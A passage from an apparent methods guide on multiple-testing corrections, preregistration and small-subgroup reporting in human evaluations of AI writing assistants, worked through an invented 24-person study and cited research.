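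In very small subgroups, the number of possible shuffles limits how small a permutation test's p-value can be. This matters once a correction lowers the threshold, as *High-dimensional randomization-based inference capitalizing on classical design and modern computing* points out for a study of 17 people. With six people per version, there are 924 possible shuffles, so the smallest two-sided p-value is 2/924, or 0.0022. If the researchers ran 12 tests in each half of the participants, the Bonferroni threshold would be 0.05/24, or 0.0021, and no result could pass, however large the difference. With two experts per version, the smallest possible p-value is 0.33.

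Testing hypotheses in a fixed order allows the full threshold of 0.05 for every test. The researchers rank their hypotheses before seeing the data, then test them in that order and stop at the first result that isn't significant. This controls the family-wise error rate because a false positive can occur only if the test of the first true null hypothesis in the sequence is significant, which happens at most 5% of the time. The gain depends on the order. Five of the six p-values above would pass if they happened to be in order from smallest to largest, but none would if the test that gave 0.20 came first.

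Researchers can also divide the significance threshold unequally, for example by giving 0.04 to the overall comparison and 0.01 to a planned interaction. Xi and colleagues recommend fixing the split in advance. They advise controlling the family-wise error rate for confirmatory claims about subgroups and the false discovery rate when looking for candidates for further study.

### How well the corrections perform

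Otero, Parapar and Barreiro (2025), in *Towards Reliable Testing for Multiple Information Retrieval System Comparisons*, compared these methods on simulated search engines. They generated 3, 5 or 10 systems from the results of a public evaluation and scored each on 10, 30 or 50 search topics. In one scenario all the systems were equally good, and in the other they all differed.

When the systems were equal, uncorrected tests produced far too many false positives. Most corrections were stricter than necessary, with false positive rates below the intended 5%. Benjamini–Yekutieli was stricter than Bonferroni here too. A permutation version of Tukey's test came closest to 5%, but it had almost no power to detect differences among 5 or 10 systems. Otero and colleagues recommend the Wilcoxon signed-rank test, which uses ranks instead of raw scores, with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. This combination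 had the most power of any corrected test, and its false positive rate with 50 topics was almost exactly 5%.

Otero and colleagues also report that corrections generally don't reduce power, but this is partly because of how they measured it. In the simulation, a test succeeded only if it detected every difference. The highest Benjamini–Hochberg threshold is 0.05, so if all the p-values are below 0.05, all of them pass. By this measure, the procedure has the same power as no correction. In a second analysis, with real data, 590 of the 595 pairs of systems differed. This also favors Benjamini–Hochberg, because its thresholds become less strict as more results are significant. A small human evaluation probably has a few real differences among many small or absent ones, and they didn't simulate that mixture.

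Their sample sizes are similar to those of many human evaluations, but their samples consist of search topics. Every system handled every topic, whereas people often use only one system. People also differ from one another in ways that topics don't. The recommended test needs paired scores, so it wouldn't work for the invented study, where each person uses one version. In an earlier simulation, also on search and recommendation systems, Ihemelandu and Ekstrand favoured Benjamini–Yekutieli. The ranking of the methods is therefore a poor guide for a study of 24 writers. With few topics, the tests had almost no power whichever correction was applied, and this finding is the most likely to carry over.

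### Twenty-five personality pairings

*Personality pairing improves human–AI collaboration* (Ju and Aral, 2025) reports a much larger experiment that shows how correction affects a search for interactions. In it, 1,258 people each made display ads with an AI agent for 40 minutes. They first completed a short questionnaire on the "Big Five" personality traits: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. The researchers prompted each agent to show a high or low level of each trait, chosen at random. The teams made 7,266 ads, which 1,168 other people rated for text, image and how likely the rater would be to click.

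Five human traits and five AI traits make 25 interactions per outcome. If pairing made no difference, testing each interaction at 0.05 would produce 1.25 false positives per outcome on average. Ju and Aral grouped the tests into families for ad quality, teamwork, productivity and performance in a field experiment, and corrected each field outcome separately. They applied Benjamini–Hochberg within each family because they wanted a list of supported findings and would accept a few false ones.

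Three pairings had the largest effects on overall ad quality, and all three lowered it.

| Human trait | AI trait | Effect on ad quality | Corrected p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion | Conscientiousness | −0.39 standard deviations | below 0.001 |
| Conscientiousness | Agreeableness | −0.29 standard deviations | 0.002 |
| Neuroticism | Conscientiousness | −0.26 standard deviations | 0.002 |

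Several weaker results for text, images or clicks also remained significant. For example, extraverted people produced better text with an extraverted AI. No pairing had a significant effect on teamwork after correction. The largest estimated effects on teamwork were about 0.2 standard deviations, and Ju and Aral say that even their sample was too small to establish effects of that size.

The choice of correction probably made no difference to the three main results. If the 25 tests of overall quality formed one family, the third-smallest p-value, which was 0.002 after Benjamini–Hochberg correction, would be about 0.006 after Bonferroni correction.

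The effect sizes are easy to misread because the model compares people at opposite ends of each trait scale. The 0.39 is how much the effect of a conscientious AI differs between the most and least extraverted people possible, so the difference between most people is smaller. A more serious concern is that the ad-quality model treats each rating as an observation. Participants made nearly six ads each, with at least three ratings per ad, so each participant had at least 17 ratings on average. The description of the model includes no adjustment for the similarity between ratings of one person's ads. Without one, the p-values for ad quality are too small. The teamwork analysis had one observation per participant, and no pairing remained significant after correction.

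### Problems that remain after correction

Bonferroni and Holm allow for any correlation between tests, but they don't correct for dependence between observations, because they assume that each p-value is already valid. In the earlier example, where four raters per genre each made 60 choices, counting the choices as independent made the standard error 3.6 times too small. Such a comparison would give a false positive about 42% of the time, even at a Bonferroni threshold for 12 tests.

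A correction also doesn't fix confounding. In the study of writing ownership, genre was confounded with the type of AI help, and a stricter significance threshold can't separate their effects.

If researchers don't report all their tests, nobody else can make the right correction. Suppose the six p-values above were the smallest of 30. The lowest, 0.004, passes a Bonferroni correction for six tests but not one for 30, where the threshold is 0.0017. Even reporting every test may not be enough. Frane (2020), in *Misguided Opposition to Multiplicity Adjustment Remains a Problem*, points out that if researchers planned no specific tests, the number they might have run is unknown, so correcting for the tests they did run gives a false sense of security.

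Results that survive a correction still tend to be exaggerated, and the correction makes this worse because it raises the smallest estimate that can be significant. With the invented study's standard error of 4.1 points, correcting for six tests raises the gap needed for significance from 8.5 points to about 11.8. If version B's true advantage is 5 points, every significant estimate in its favour is at least 2.4 times the true value. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* recommends checking the size of such effects in new data or shrinking the estimates, as multilevel models do.

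### The case against routine correction

Suppose version B's advantage in the invented study is 11 points for short stories (p ≈ 0.035), 4 for cover letters (p ≈ 0.42) and 3 for news reports (p ≈ 0.55). A Bonferroni correction for three genres lowers the significance threshold to 0.0167, so the short-story result is no longer significant.

Rothman (1990) argues in *No adjustments are needed for multiple comparisons* that routine correction treats chance as the default explanation for everything researchers observe, which undermines empirical research's premise that nature follows regular laws. He adds that correction makes researchers miss real effects, and that they should be willing to explore leads that may turn out to be wrong. On this view, the short-story result is worth pursuing without correction.

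That is good advice about what to study next, especially when repeating a study takes only a few weeks. But using it to draw conclusions leads to fewer errors only if enough of the tested effects are real. Pawitan and Sjölander describe how geneticists changed their practice after they had spent years pursuing links between single genes and diseases, and few of those links replicated. Studies that scan the whole genome now use a threshold of 0.00000005, based on the Bonferroni correction. Small subgroup comparisons are more like those early genetics studies than like the world Rothman describes, where real associations are common.

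Perneger (1998), in *What's wrong with Bonferroni adjustments*, objects that correction makes the meaning of a result depend on how many other tests the researchers ran. He compares this to a doctor who considers a patient's blood count abnormal, but would call it normal if the patient had also had another test. In the invented study, the short-story result would be significant if the researchers had asked people to write only stories. Perneger also asks which tests belong to the family, since it could include those in later papers or even every test in a researcher's career. He expects researchers to respond by publishing one p-value at a time.

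Perneger generally opposes correction, but he accepts it when researchers repeat the same comparison in many subgroups without a prior reason to expect the effect to differ between them. Many small evaluations fit this description. If researchers tested three genres with no hypothesis about genre, for example, he would accept a correction, although he would prefer them simply to describe what they tested and why. Researchers who cite him to justify uncorrected subgroup tests may have missed this exception.

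Frane argues that the boundaries of a family of tests are somewhat subjective but not arbitrary, like many other decisions in planning a study. Readers are usually interested in one investigation, so that is a more sensible unit than a single test or a researcher's whole career. Frane also argues that a Bonferroni correction allows a conclusion about each hypothesis, because it limits the chance of any false positive even when some effects are real. This corrects Perneger's claim that the method can show only that some difference exists somewhere.

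### Rubin's distinction between claims

In *Inconsistent Multiple Testing Corrections*, Rubin (2024) argues that the need for correction depends on what researchers conclude. "Version B is better in some genre" is true if it is better in at least one of the three, so the researchers have three chances to make a false claim and need a correction. "Version B is better for short stories" depends on one test, whose error rate stays at 5% however many other tests they run. (Neither claim means that version B helps more with short stories than with other genres, which would need an interaction test.)

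Rubin thinks that researchers often correct for a joint claim about several tests and then make a separate claim about each one. He cites a review by García-Pérez of 109 psychology articles that used corrections, all of which interpreted each test separately. In one of Rubin's examples, researchers compared two ways of studying and found p-values of 0.003 for students' expected learning and 0.048 for their actual learning. Using a corrected threshold of 0.025, they reported only the first difference as significant. Rubin would have used 0.05 for each test, since the researchers drew separate conclusions about the two outcomes.

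Rubin is right that running more tests doesn't change the error rate of any one of them. But researchers may reasonably want to limit the chance that their paper contains any false claim, and a correction does that. Oddly, Rubin's rule would also let the researchers in the invented study, with p = 0.035, say that version B is better for short stories but not that it is better in some genre, although the first claim implies the second.

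The disagreement is sharpest when researchers report only their significant results. *p-Hacking Inflates Type I Error Rates in the Error Statistical Approach* (Rubin, 2026) contrasts Rubin's view with that of the philosopher Deborah Mayo, who holds that the relevant error rate covers every test the researchers ran. If they run 20 independent tests and report the only significant one, that rate is 64% for Mayo and 5% for Rubin. Rubin argues by analogy that if 20 athletes are tested for drugs, publishing only a positive result doesn't make the test less accurate for that athlete.

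The analogy works for the athlete but not for someone who sees only the published positives. If none of the 20 had taken drugs, every published positive would be false. Readers of a subgroup finding are in the same position, because they want to know how often the findings that reach them are wrong. Rubin accepts that hiding null results can bias what people conclude from a study, but he doesn't count this as a higher error rate. For someone deciding whether to believe the short-story result, the bias matters more than whether it counts as a higher error rate.

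### The case for a study-wide correction

People often base a single decision on several results from a study. Frane gives the example of a treatment that would win approval if it beat a placebo on any one of five outcomes. Without correction, a useless treatment would have about a 23% chance of a significant difference on at least one of them. Suppose a company will adopt version B if it is significantly better on any of the four scales in any of the three genres. If the versions are equally good and the 12 tests are independent, the company has about a 26% chance of adopting B for a benefit that doesn't exist.

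The company should correct for all 12 tests, which lowers the significance threshold to 0.0042. An advantage in short stories would then have to be nearly 16 points to be significant. Because the correction makes real differences much harder to detect in a small study, a single overall comparison would usually serve the company better. However, study-wide control does not have to cover every number in the report. Frane would not adjust a main confirmatory test for a set of descriptive follow-up analyses.

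Rubin argues on his web page *multiple testing* that researchers needn't worry about "erroneous answers to questions that they are not asking". If nobody will act on the claim that version B is better somewhere, he sees no reason to control the error rate for that claim. This is a good argument against automatically correcting for every test in a study, but it doesn't apply to the company, which is asking whether B is better anywhere.

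*Multiplicity adjustment approaches in publicly funded multi-arm trials* reviewed British medical trials that compared several treatments and found that most didn't correct for multiple comparisons. The most common approach, in 38% of trials, was not to mention the issue.

### Choosing the family

The choice of family can determine whether a result is significant. In *Paternalism and Deliberation* (2025), an experiment on how people make rules for others, one test had an uncorrected p-value of 0.009. After Holm's correction, it was 0.017 in a family of two tests on the same topic and 0.077 in a family of all the preregistered tests. The researchers preferred the smaller family because the other tests concerned a different kind of outcome, but they reported both figures so readers could judge the choice.

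*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of language models, groups tests into the same family if the researchers could have picked out the best result from among them. *When to Adjust for Multiple Testing* (Hoffmann, Lemster and colleagues, 2026) develops this idea into a general principle that researchers should correct if, and only if, they emphasize some results over others because of their small p-values. The family then consists of all the tests whose results could have been emphasized for that reason. A planned main comparison stays outside it because the researchers would have reported it prominently whatever the result.

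Hoffmann and colleagues say this principle closes a loophole in Rubin's. A drug company could test three doses, find that only the third works, and avoid a correction by saying it made three separate decisions. Under their principle, recommending the third dose because of its p-value is a form of emphasis, so the company has to correct for all three.

This seems the most useful of the proposed rules for the short-story result. If the researchers would have highlighted whichever genre came out best, they should correct for three genres, and p = 0.035 isn't low enough. If they chose short stories as their main question beforehand, they need no correction. They could also report all three uncorrected p-values with equal emphasis, but then they couldn't recommend version B for short stories because of the smallest one.

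The rule still depends on information that readers often lack. Pawitan and Sjölander describe a cancer drug trial with ten outcomes, in which the smallest p-value, for a measure of how well patients could function, was 0.007. Corrected for ten tests, it is 0.07, but it would need no correction if the researchers had named that outcome in advance as their main interest. Because the data are the same either way, a reader can tell which p-value applies only if the researchers recorded their choice before seeing the results.

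## Preregistration and the planning of subgroup analyses

Preregistration creates such a record. Before collecting data, researchers post their hypotheses and planned analyses on a website that date-stamps them, such as AsPredicted or the Open Science Framework. The plan limits false positives only if it is specific. Suppose the plan for the invented study gives "writing quality" as the outcome but doesn't explain how to combine the four scales. The researchers can then test each scale and report whichever differs most. If the versions are equally good and the scales correlate at 0.5, this approach produces a false positive about 16% of the time instead of 5%.

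### What a plan has to fix

A plan has to fix the primary outcome, the rule for excluding people or data, the definition of each subgroup, the statistical model, the family of tests and the rule for when to stop recruiting. Researchers who leave any of these open can settle it later, once they know which option gives the better result. The family of tests is easy to forget, but choosing a different one can change whether a result is significant.

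AsPredicted's short form covers most of this list. *Preregistering NLP research* (van Miltenburg, van der Lee and Krahmer, 2021) reprints its questions and points out that the answer about measures should include any cut-offs for dividing participants into groups. *Challenges and Solutions to Pre- and Post-Randomization Subgroup Analyses*, which gives guidelines for medical trials, adds that researchers should rank their subgroup hypotheses by plausibility, calculate the power for each and write down what they would conclude from the results.

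A plan for the invented study could be as short as this:

| Item | Plan |
|---|---|
| Data so far | None |
| Hypothesis | The quality of people's writing differs between version A and version B |
| Primary outcome | Each person's average score over all four scales and all their texts |
| Sample and stopping rule | 24 people, 12 per version, in random order of assignment; no analysis until all 24 have finished |
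| Exclusions | Only people who submit no texts; none because of their scores |
| Confirmatory test | One two-sided t-test on the personal averages, at a threshold of 0.05 |
| Family of tests | The confirmatory test alone, so no correction |
| Exploratory analysis | Version B's advantage in news reports, short stories and cover letters, each with a 95% interval and no p-value |

If short stories then show the largest advantage, the researchers can report it, but readers will know that short stories were one of three genres and that nobody predicted the result. The plan leaves out p-values for the genres so nobody mistakes the largest gap for a test result. *Challenges and Solutions* gives the same advice about any hypothesis that comes from the data.

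### Registered reports and the case for planning in language research

With an ordinary preregistration, nobody has to read the plan before the study starts. In a registered report, the researchers submit their plan to a journal, and reviewers can ask for changes before any data exist. Once the journal accepts the plan, it commits to publishing the results whatever they are, as long as the researchers follow the plan or explain their changes. This removes the incentive to find something significant in order to get published. Reviewers can also point out that a sample is too small while there is still time to enlarge it.

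When van Miltenburg and colleagues argued for preregistration in natural language processing, it was almost unknown in the field. They searched the field's main archive and found four papers that mentioned it, two of which shared a preregistration. They knew of no journal in the field that offered registered reports. They argue mainly that a preregistered plan separates exploratory findings, which suggest hypotheses, from confirmatory ones, which test them. They add that writing a plan takes little extra work, since an ethics application requires a similar description, and that researchers who fear being scooped can keep the plan private until they publish.

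Language researchers often reuse public datasets, which makes preregistration difficult because the data exist before the plan does. Van Miltenburg and colleagues think reusing data is usually acceptable if the system's outputs and scores don't exist yet. Researchers can also preregister only the human evaluation, which seems the best place to start because the ratings are always new.

### Objections and replies

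*A Two-Sided Discussion of Preregistration of NLP Research* (Søgaard, Hershcovich and de Lhoneux, 2023) presents a dialogue in which one invented philosopher, Socart, doubts the value of preregistration and another, Zeny, defends it.

Socart argues that much research begins with curiosity about a model, and that researchers couldn't have predicted which questions would turn out to be interesting. Zeny replies that exploratory work needn't be preregistered. Socart answers that the boundary between exploratory and confirmatory work is easy to blur, since researchers can look up a published hypothesis that fits their result and present the study as a test of it. Socart adds that if preregistered papers become more prestigious, students will avoid exploration. Zeny would welcome some bias towards confirmatory work.

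Another objection to preregistration is that letting researchers change their hypothesis after seeing the results can keep them from doing something worse, such as searching for data that support the original one. For example, Ann and Bob both expect the same technique to perform best. Ann finds that another technique does, and publishes that result as if she had expected it. Bob keeps trying datasets until his favourite performs best. Socart prefers Ann's behaviour. Zeny answers that Ann can relabel her study as exploratory, which preregistration should allow.

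They also disagree about whether preregistration would bring more negative results into print. Researchers can peek at their data and preregister only the hypothesis that looks promising, so Zeny proposes registering before data collection. Socart objects that this allows only one preregistered study per dataset, but Zeny thinks more new test data would be good. Socart adds that negative results are scarce partly because they are hard to establish, since a single failure doesn't rule out a technique, while a single success shows that it can work. Zeny concedes this and claims only that reviewers who judge a plan before the results can't mark it down for a negative outcome.

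Socart also worries that researchers will rush to register ideas to claim them. Zeny would let other groups register and pursue the same idea. When Socart says that changing a registered plan after a negative result means extra paperwork, Zeny answers that the paperwork must be light. But Zeny does not answer the related worry that people who have publicly predicted a result will become more attached to it.

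The last objection is that stricter standards also cause researchers to miss true findings, which outweighs the benefit where mistakes do little harm. Zeny replies that exploratory research can still take risks. Søgaard and colleagues themselves propose requiring preregistration only for confirmatory research where a false positive would have serious consequences, as in medical or legal decision support. They reason that other researchers can quickly correct mistakes in the rest of the field. Mistakes in human evaluations are harder to correct quickly because every repeat needs new participants, and writing an eight-line plan takes little work compared with repeating a study.

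### Departures from the plan

Rubin (2024) argues in *Preregistration does not improve the transparent evaluation of severity in Popper's philosophy* that a plan that allows changes is no better than no plan for judging how strict a test was. Rubin's reason is that researchers who are willing to change the plan whenever the data present a problem would run different tests in different imagined repeats of the study. Nobody knows how many different tests there would be, so nobody can calculate the error rate.

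Rubin gives the example of a researcher who plans Student's t-test, which assumes that scores vary equally in both groups, and switches to Welch's t-test when they don't. In the invented study, which has 12 people in each group, the two tests give the same t-value and Welch's p-value is never smaller, so the switch can't create a false positive. Dropping a participant after seeing the scores is much riskier. Readers often can't calculate the exact error rate after a deviation, but with the original plan they can judge the kind of deviation and ask for the planned analysis as well.

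They will have to do this often. In the estimates Rubin collects, an average of about three quarters of preregistered studies depart from their plans.

| Field | Studies | Share with at least one deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology, lowest estimate | 98 | 59% |
| Psychology, highest estimate | 27 | 93% |
| Neuroscience | 92 | 84% |
| Trials of exercise for cancer patients | 31 | 87% |
| Gambling research | 20 | 65% (undisclosed deviations only) |

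These figures count trivial changes along with serious ones. The evidence on subgroup analyses is more worrying. *A systematic review of comparisons between protocols or registrations and full reports* describes a study of 515 medical trials. Of these, 26% reported subgroup analyses that their protocols didn't mention, and 12% left out planned ones. About a third of the published statements that a subgroup analysis was planned had no support in the protocol. In a smaller study in the same review, researchers had planned 149 subgroup analyses in their grant applications but reported only 46 of them, along with 143 new ones.

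*Outcome Discrepancies and Selective Reporting* examined 137 trials from five leading journals and found that 54% reported subgroup analyses that were missing from the public registry. Some of these may have been in a longer protocol, but even a protocol may not help much. Taji Heravi, Gryaznov and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Planned Subgroup Analysis in Protocols of Randomized Clinical Trials*, cite an earlier study in which most protocols from 2000 to 2003 that planned a subgroup analysis lacked essentials such as a definition of the subgroups or a hypothesis, so almost any subgroup analysis would have been consistent with the plan.

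Reviewers often don't check a paper against its registered plan. Cummins, Clarke and colleagues (2026), in *RegCheck*, cite a survey in which only 34% of reviewers for medical journals had looked at a trial's registry entry in the previous two years. Their tool uses a language model to compare a plan with the finished paper on points the user chooses, and shows the relevant passages from both so the user can check the result. They are still evaluating how well it works.

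### Does planning change the results?

Evidence on the effects of preregistration is mixed. *Preregistration in practice* compared psychology studies that had earned a preregistration prize or badge with similar studies that hadn't. Contrary to the researchers' expectations, the preregistered studies had just as many positive results and effects just as large, but they had larger samples and more of them included a power analysis. *Brain Association Studies in 2024* found that 81% of 26 preregistered studies reported a significant effect, compared with 97% of 489 others, but the preregistered studies did not have larger samples. Researchers chose whether to preregister in both comparisons, so neither can separate the effect of preregistration from other differences in how those researchers work.

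The same problem affects the most relevant evidence on subgroups. In *Investigations of Heterogeneity in Diagnostic Test Accuracy Meta-Analysis*, Mischinger, Ernst and colleagues (2026) examined 100 meta-analyses that combined studies of how accurately a medical test detects a disease. Sixty-one investigated why accuracy varied between studies, for example by comparing groups of patients or settings. Mischinger and colleagues could tell whether the investigation was planned for 43 of these 61.

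| Investigation | Meta-analyses | Median number of subgroup variables |
|---|---|---|
| Fully planned | 19 | 1 |
| Purely post hoc | 14 | 5 |
| Partly planned | 10 | 8 |

The differences are large (p < 0.001, uncorrected for the review's many other tests), and the meta-analyses in the three groups combined similar numbers of studies. Those that found a significant subgroup difference had also examined more variables (median 5) than those that tested and found none (median 1.5), as would be expected if some of the findings were false positives.

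But the table doesn't prove that planning caused the restraint. Careful researchers may write plans and also test few variables, and would have tested few even without a plan. Results that vary in puzzling ways may also prompt researchers to look for explanations they hadn't thought of beforehand.

The categories also produce part of the pattern, because one unplanned variable is enough to make an investigation "partly planned". Suppose each variable has an independent 70% chance of being in the plan, however many are examined. An investigation of one variable is then fully planned 70% of the time, but an investigation of eight only 6% of the time. This could explain much of the gap between the fully and partly planned groups, though not why the purely post hoc investigations examined five variables. Only an experiment that randomly assigned researchers to write a plan could settle the question.

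### Preregistration in studies of people and AI

In interviews for *Embracing Transparency* (2024), several early-career researchers in human-computer interaction said they had never preregistered a study. Many thought preregistration was only for quantitative research or for studies with a hypothesis. One believed that researchers can't change their method after preregistering, and another had never tried it because people in the field publish mainly at a few large conferences.

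*Confirmation bias* (2025), a study of people checking an AI system's answers, usefully discloses how it departed from its preregistered plan. The researchers had planned two waves of 70 and 36 participants. Only 67 people finished the first wave, so they recruited 39 for the second to keep the planned total of 106. They also changed how they rewarded participants between the waves and added a group without assistance, neither of which was planned. Readers can therefore see that the researchers didn't extend recruitment in search of a better result, but that the two waves aren't strictly comparable.

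Plans for AI studies also need to cover choices that older preregistration forms omit. Vaccaro (2026), in *Preregistration for Experiments with AI Agents*, ran an experiment on whether language models' estimates drift towards a number they have just seen. She varied the model, the prompt, the treatment of outliers and other details to produce 2,430 versions of the experiment. Depending on the version, the effect was strongly positive, absent or strongly negative. In her template, she therefore asks for exact model versions, full prompts and a history of pilot testing, including how many prompts the researchers tried. The template is meant for experiments with AI agents as participants, but the pilot history matters just as much in a human evaluation. If researchers tried five versions of a writing assistant on friends and registered the one that did best, they should tell readers.

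### What a plan can't fix

A registered test can still have too little power. The plan above has only a 22% chance of detecting a 5-point advantage, and the laboratory trial with 153 novices gave an imprecise result despite its preregistered outcome and power calculation.

Registration doesn't remove confounding either. It would not have separated genre from AI help in Zhang and colleagues' study of writing ownership.

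A subgroup comparison can also mislead when the subgroup depends on what people do after the study assigns them a condition. Hirji and Fagerland (2009), in *Outcome based subgroup analysis*, call such subgroups "improper". Their example is a heart trial that compares the severity of chest pain among survivors only, although the treatment may affect who survives. In the invented study, researchers might plan to compare only people who used the assistant at least ten times. Suppose half the participants are strong writers who score 70 and half are weak writers who score 50, whichever version they use. If everyone assigned version A uses it that often, but only the strong writers assigned version B do, the subgroup averages will be 60 for A and 70 for B. Version B will appear to be 10 points better, even though each person would score the same with either version.

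*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation*, published in 2026, covers most of these problems. Under the guidelines, researchers should name subgroups and outcomes in advance, choose subgroups for theoretical reasons, and use interaction terms instead of separate tests. They should make the sample large enough for the planned comparisons and label any other analyses as exploratory. They should also measure participants' expertise and their familiarity with AI before assigning them to conditions, and balance the conditions on both. Finally, they should report results with and without any exclusions, and log departures from the plan as they happen.

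The list of possible subgroups includes patterns of AI use. Researchers can safely define subgroups this way if they ask participants about their past habits before the study, but it is improper to use patterns measured during the study.

The guidelines' advice on power is the hardest to follow. With their stricter threshold for new claims and an effect of d = 0.35, a study needs about 440 people to reach 80% power for the overall comparison. By the fourfold rule, which the guidelines use, it needs about 1,750 for an interaction of the same size. Few human evaluations are that large. Under the guidelines, smaller ones should state that they lack the power for subgroup analysis.

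### Post hoc findings and new participants

Researchers don't have to discard what they find by exploring. In *Evaluating the Validity of Post-Hoc Subgroup Inferences*, Lee and Rubin (2016) argue that post hoc subgroup results vary in validity. (This is the statistician Donald Rubin, not the Mark Rubin who wrote about corrections and deviations.) They argue that one can calculate a valid p-value if one knows exactly how the researchers arrived at the subgroup, and that one may be able to put bounds on the p-value if the procedure is uncertain. In a pharmaceutical dispute they studied, results that had looked highly significant became far less so once Lee and Rubin accounted for the search that had probably produced them.

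In the invented study, the p-value for short stories was 0.035, but the strength of that evidence depends on how the researchers chose the result. If they picked the best of three genres, and results in different genres correlate at 0.5, chance alone would produce a p-value that small about 9% of the time. If 0.035 was the smallest of 12 p-values, for four scales in three genres, the figure would be about 24%. A reader who knows only that the search was somewhere between these two can still conclude that the evidence is weak. If the researchers might also have divided people by age, experience and task order, even 24% is too low.

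A better way to test a post hoc finding is to recruit new participants. An alternative is to split the original sample, using some participants to find subgroups and others to test them. *Adaptive sample splitting for randomization tests* (2025) develops an efficient way to do this. But with 24 people, an even split leaves 12 for the test, or six per version.

The new study has to test both versions on new people, rather than compare new stories from version B with the old ones from version A. Lee and Rubin discuss this kind of comparison in *Valid randomization‐based p‐values for partially post hoc subgroup analyses* (2015), which grew out of a debate about a medical device. The researchers chose short stories because the gap was large, probably in part because the people using version A happened to write poor ones. Reusing their stories keeps that bad luck in the comparison. With groups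 of equal size, it accounts for about half of the original exaggeration on average.

For a proper test, the researchers would preregister one comparison of short stories, recruit new people and randomly assign them to the two versions. If the versions are equally good, this test has a 2.5% chance of finding a significant advantage for version B, however many comparisons the researchers made in the first study. They should use several story prompts and would need a second genre to test for an interaction.

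The researchers shouldn't base the second study's sample size on the 11-point advantage from the first. They noticed that advantage because it was large, so it is probably exaggerated. Planning for 11 points would suggest about 40 people writing one story each. If the true advantage is 5 points, a study of that size has about a one-in-four chance of detecting it. Reaching 80% power would take about 185 people, or about 125 if each person wrote three stories.

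## Descriptive reporting, intervals and pooled estimates

Many researchers never get to recruit a second group of participants, and the subgroups in their first study are too small to test. They can still describe what happened in each subgroup, report an interval for each effect, or estimate the effects together.

### Describing a small subgroup

Suppose 4 of the 24 people in the invented study are professional writers, two per version. Their short stories score 52 and 78 with version A, and 71 and 75 with version B. A chart of the averages, 65 and 73, makes version B look 8 points better for professionals. The individual scores show that someone using version A wrote the best of the four stories, and that the gap depends on one weak story, which scored 52.

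When a subgroup has this few people, researchers should print every score or plot each one as a dot. For larger subgroups, they should give the number of people, the average and the standard deviation for each version. They should also list every split they examined, including those where they found nothing. *EVALUATION CARDS* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) proposes a public record that traces each published AI score to the split and metric behind it. This would help readers see which part of the data a claim is based on, but it can't reveal unpublished splits.

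*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, which had five people per group, argues that formal testing makes no sense for such studies because people differ too much in aptitude and motivation. It still recommends large samples, with a rule of thumb based on how likely a determined person would be to give up after a failed attempt. If that chance is 1%, the group with AI should have about 100 people, so that the study can detect successes that occur about 1% of the time.

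That rule is a little optimistic. The chance of seeing at least one such success is 5% with five people, 63% with 100 and 95% with about 300. By the same arithmetic, if none of the 12 people using version B loses any work, the true share of users who would could still be as high as 22%.

Counting cases this way suits questions about whether something can happen, since one case is enough to answer them. But when a study compares two groups of five people who vary a lot, the difference between their averages is unreliable whether or not anyone calculates a p-value.

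### A journal without p-values

Leaving out significance tests doesn't stop researchers from drawing conclusions. In 2015, the journal *Basic and Applied Social Psychology* banned p-values and confidence intervals and asked for strong descriptive statistics instead. *Assessing the Statistical Analyses Used in Basic and Applied Social Psychology* (2019) examined the 31 articles the journal published in 2016. Seven of them gave enough detail to calculate p-values for a total of 64 standardised effects (d), and half of these effects were not significant at 0.05.

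One article was about whether reading about protests changes people's belief that the world is just. Its title says the effect depends on how much readers identify with the protesters. The interaction behind that claim was 0.10 with a standard error of 0.08, so its 95% interval runs from about −0.06 to 0.26. The article's chart showed only 3.0 to 3.8 on the scale, which made the difference look large. Other articles described their samples carefully in the results section but made broad claims in the title, abstract or conclusion.

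The review has no comparison group. It didn't check whether authors in the same journal overstated their results less before the ban, and many researchers overstate results even when they have p-values. It also examined what authors wrote rather than what readers concluded. It does show that descriptive reporting doesn't prevent strong claims.

Conventional labels for effect sizes add to the problem. Following the psychologist Jacob Cohen, many researchers call a d of 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. If the two versions in the invented study are equally good, chance alone will produce an observed d of at least 0.2 in either direction in more than 60% of studies, and at least 0.5 in about 23%. Calling such a result "a small effect" suggests that the study found a real difference.

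Descriptive results are better worded as claims about the people in the study. For example, researchers can accurately write "The two professionals using version B averaged 8 points more than the two using version A", but not "Version B helps professionals", even as a heading above an accurate paragraph. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* includes sample wording for the conclusions that different kinds of evidence support.

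Charts of subgroups should show individual scores, use the same axis for every subgroup and cover enough of the scale that small differences don't look large. A line marking the overall effect lets readers compare each subgroup with it. Listing the subgroups in a fixed order, rather than by effect size, avoids drawing attention to the one with the largest effect. Any error bars need a label saying whether they show the standard deviation of the scores or a confidence interval for the average, because the two mean different things.

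### What an interval adds, and what selection takes away

A confidence interval shows how imprecise an estimate from a small subgroup is. If short-story scores have a standard deviation of 12 points, the 95% interval for the professionals' 8-point gap runs from about −17 to 33. *Assessing the Statistical Analyses Used in Basic and Applied Social Psychology* quotes Cohen, who suspected that researchers rarely report intervals because "they are so embarrassingly large!"

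Here are the intervals for the three genres in the earlier example, with all 24 people included.

| Genre | Version B's advantage | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Short stories | 11 | 0.8 to 21.2 |
| Cover letters | 4 | −6.2 to 14.2 |
| News reports | 3 | −7.2 to 13.2 |

The intervals overlap so much that a reader is unlikely to conclude that version B works only for stories. A list saying "significant, not significant, not significant" would invite exactly that mistake. (Overlap is only a rough guide, and the proper check is an interaction test.)

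However, a 95% interval that excludes zero is equivalent to a p-value below 0.05, so anyone who scans a table for such intervals is testing every row. If the researchers report only the short stories, the multiple comparisons problem returns. If the versions are equally good and the 12 intervals are independent, the interval farthest from zero will miss the true value 46% of the time, which is the family-wise error rate for 12 tests.

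Selection also affects intervals when there is a real effect. Suppose the researchers mention a genre only if its interval excludes zero. Under the normal approximation, about 85% of the intervals they mention will contain version B's true advantage if it is 5 points, but only about 60% will if it is 2.5 points. If there is no advantage, none will contain the true value, because that value is zero and the researchers have left out every interval that contains it.

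Reporting all the intervals with equal emphasis avoids this. Researchers who want to highlight one interval can apply a correction that widens them all. With three genres, a Bonferroni correction widens the short-story interval to about −2 to 24.

### Showing that two versions are equal

A non-significant difference doesn't show that two versions are equally good. To support that claim, researchers need an equivalence test.

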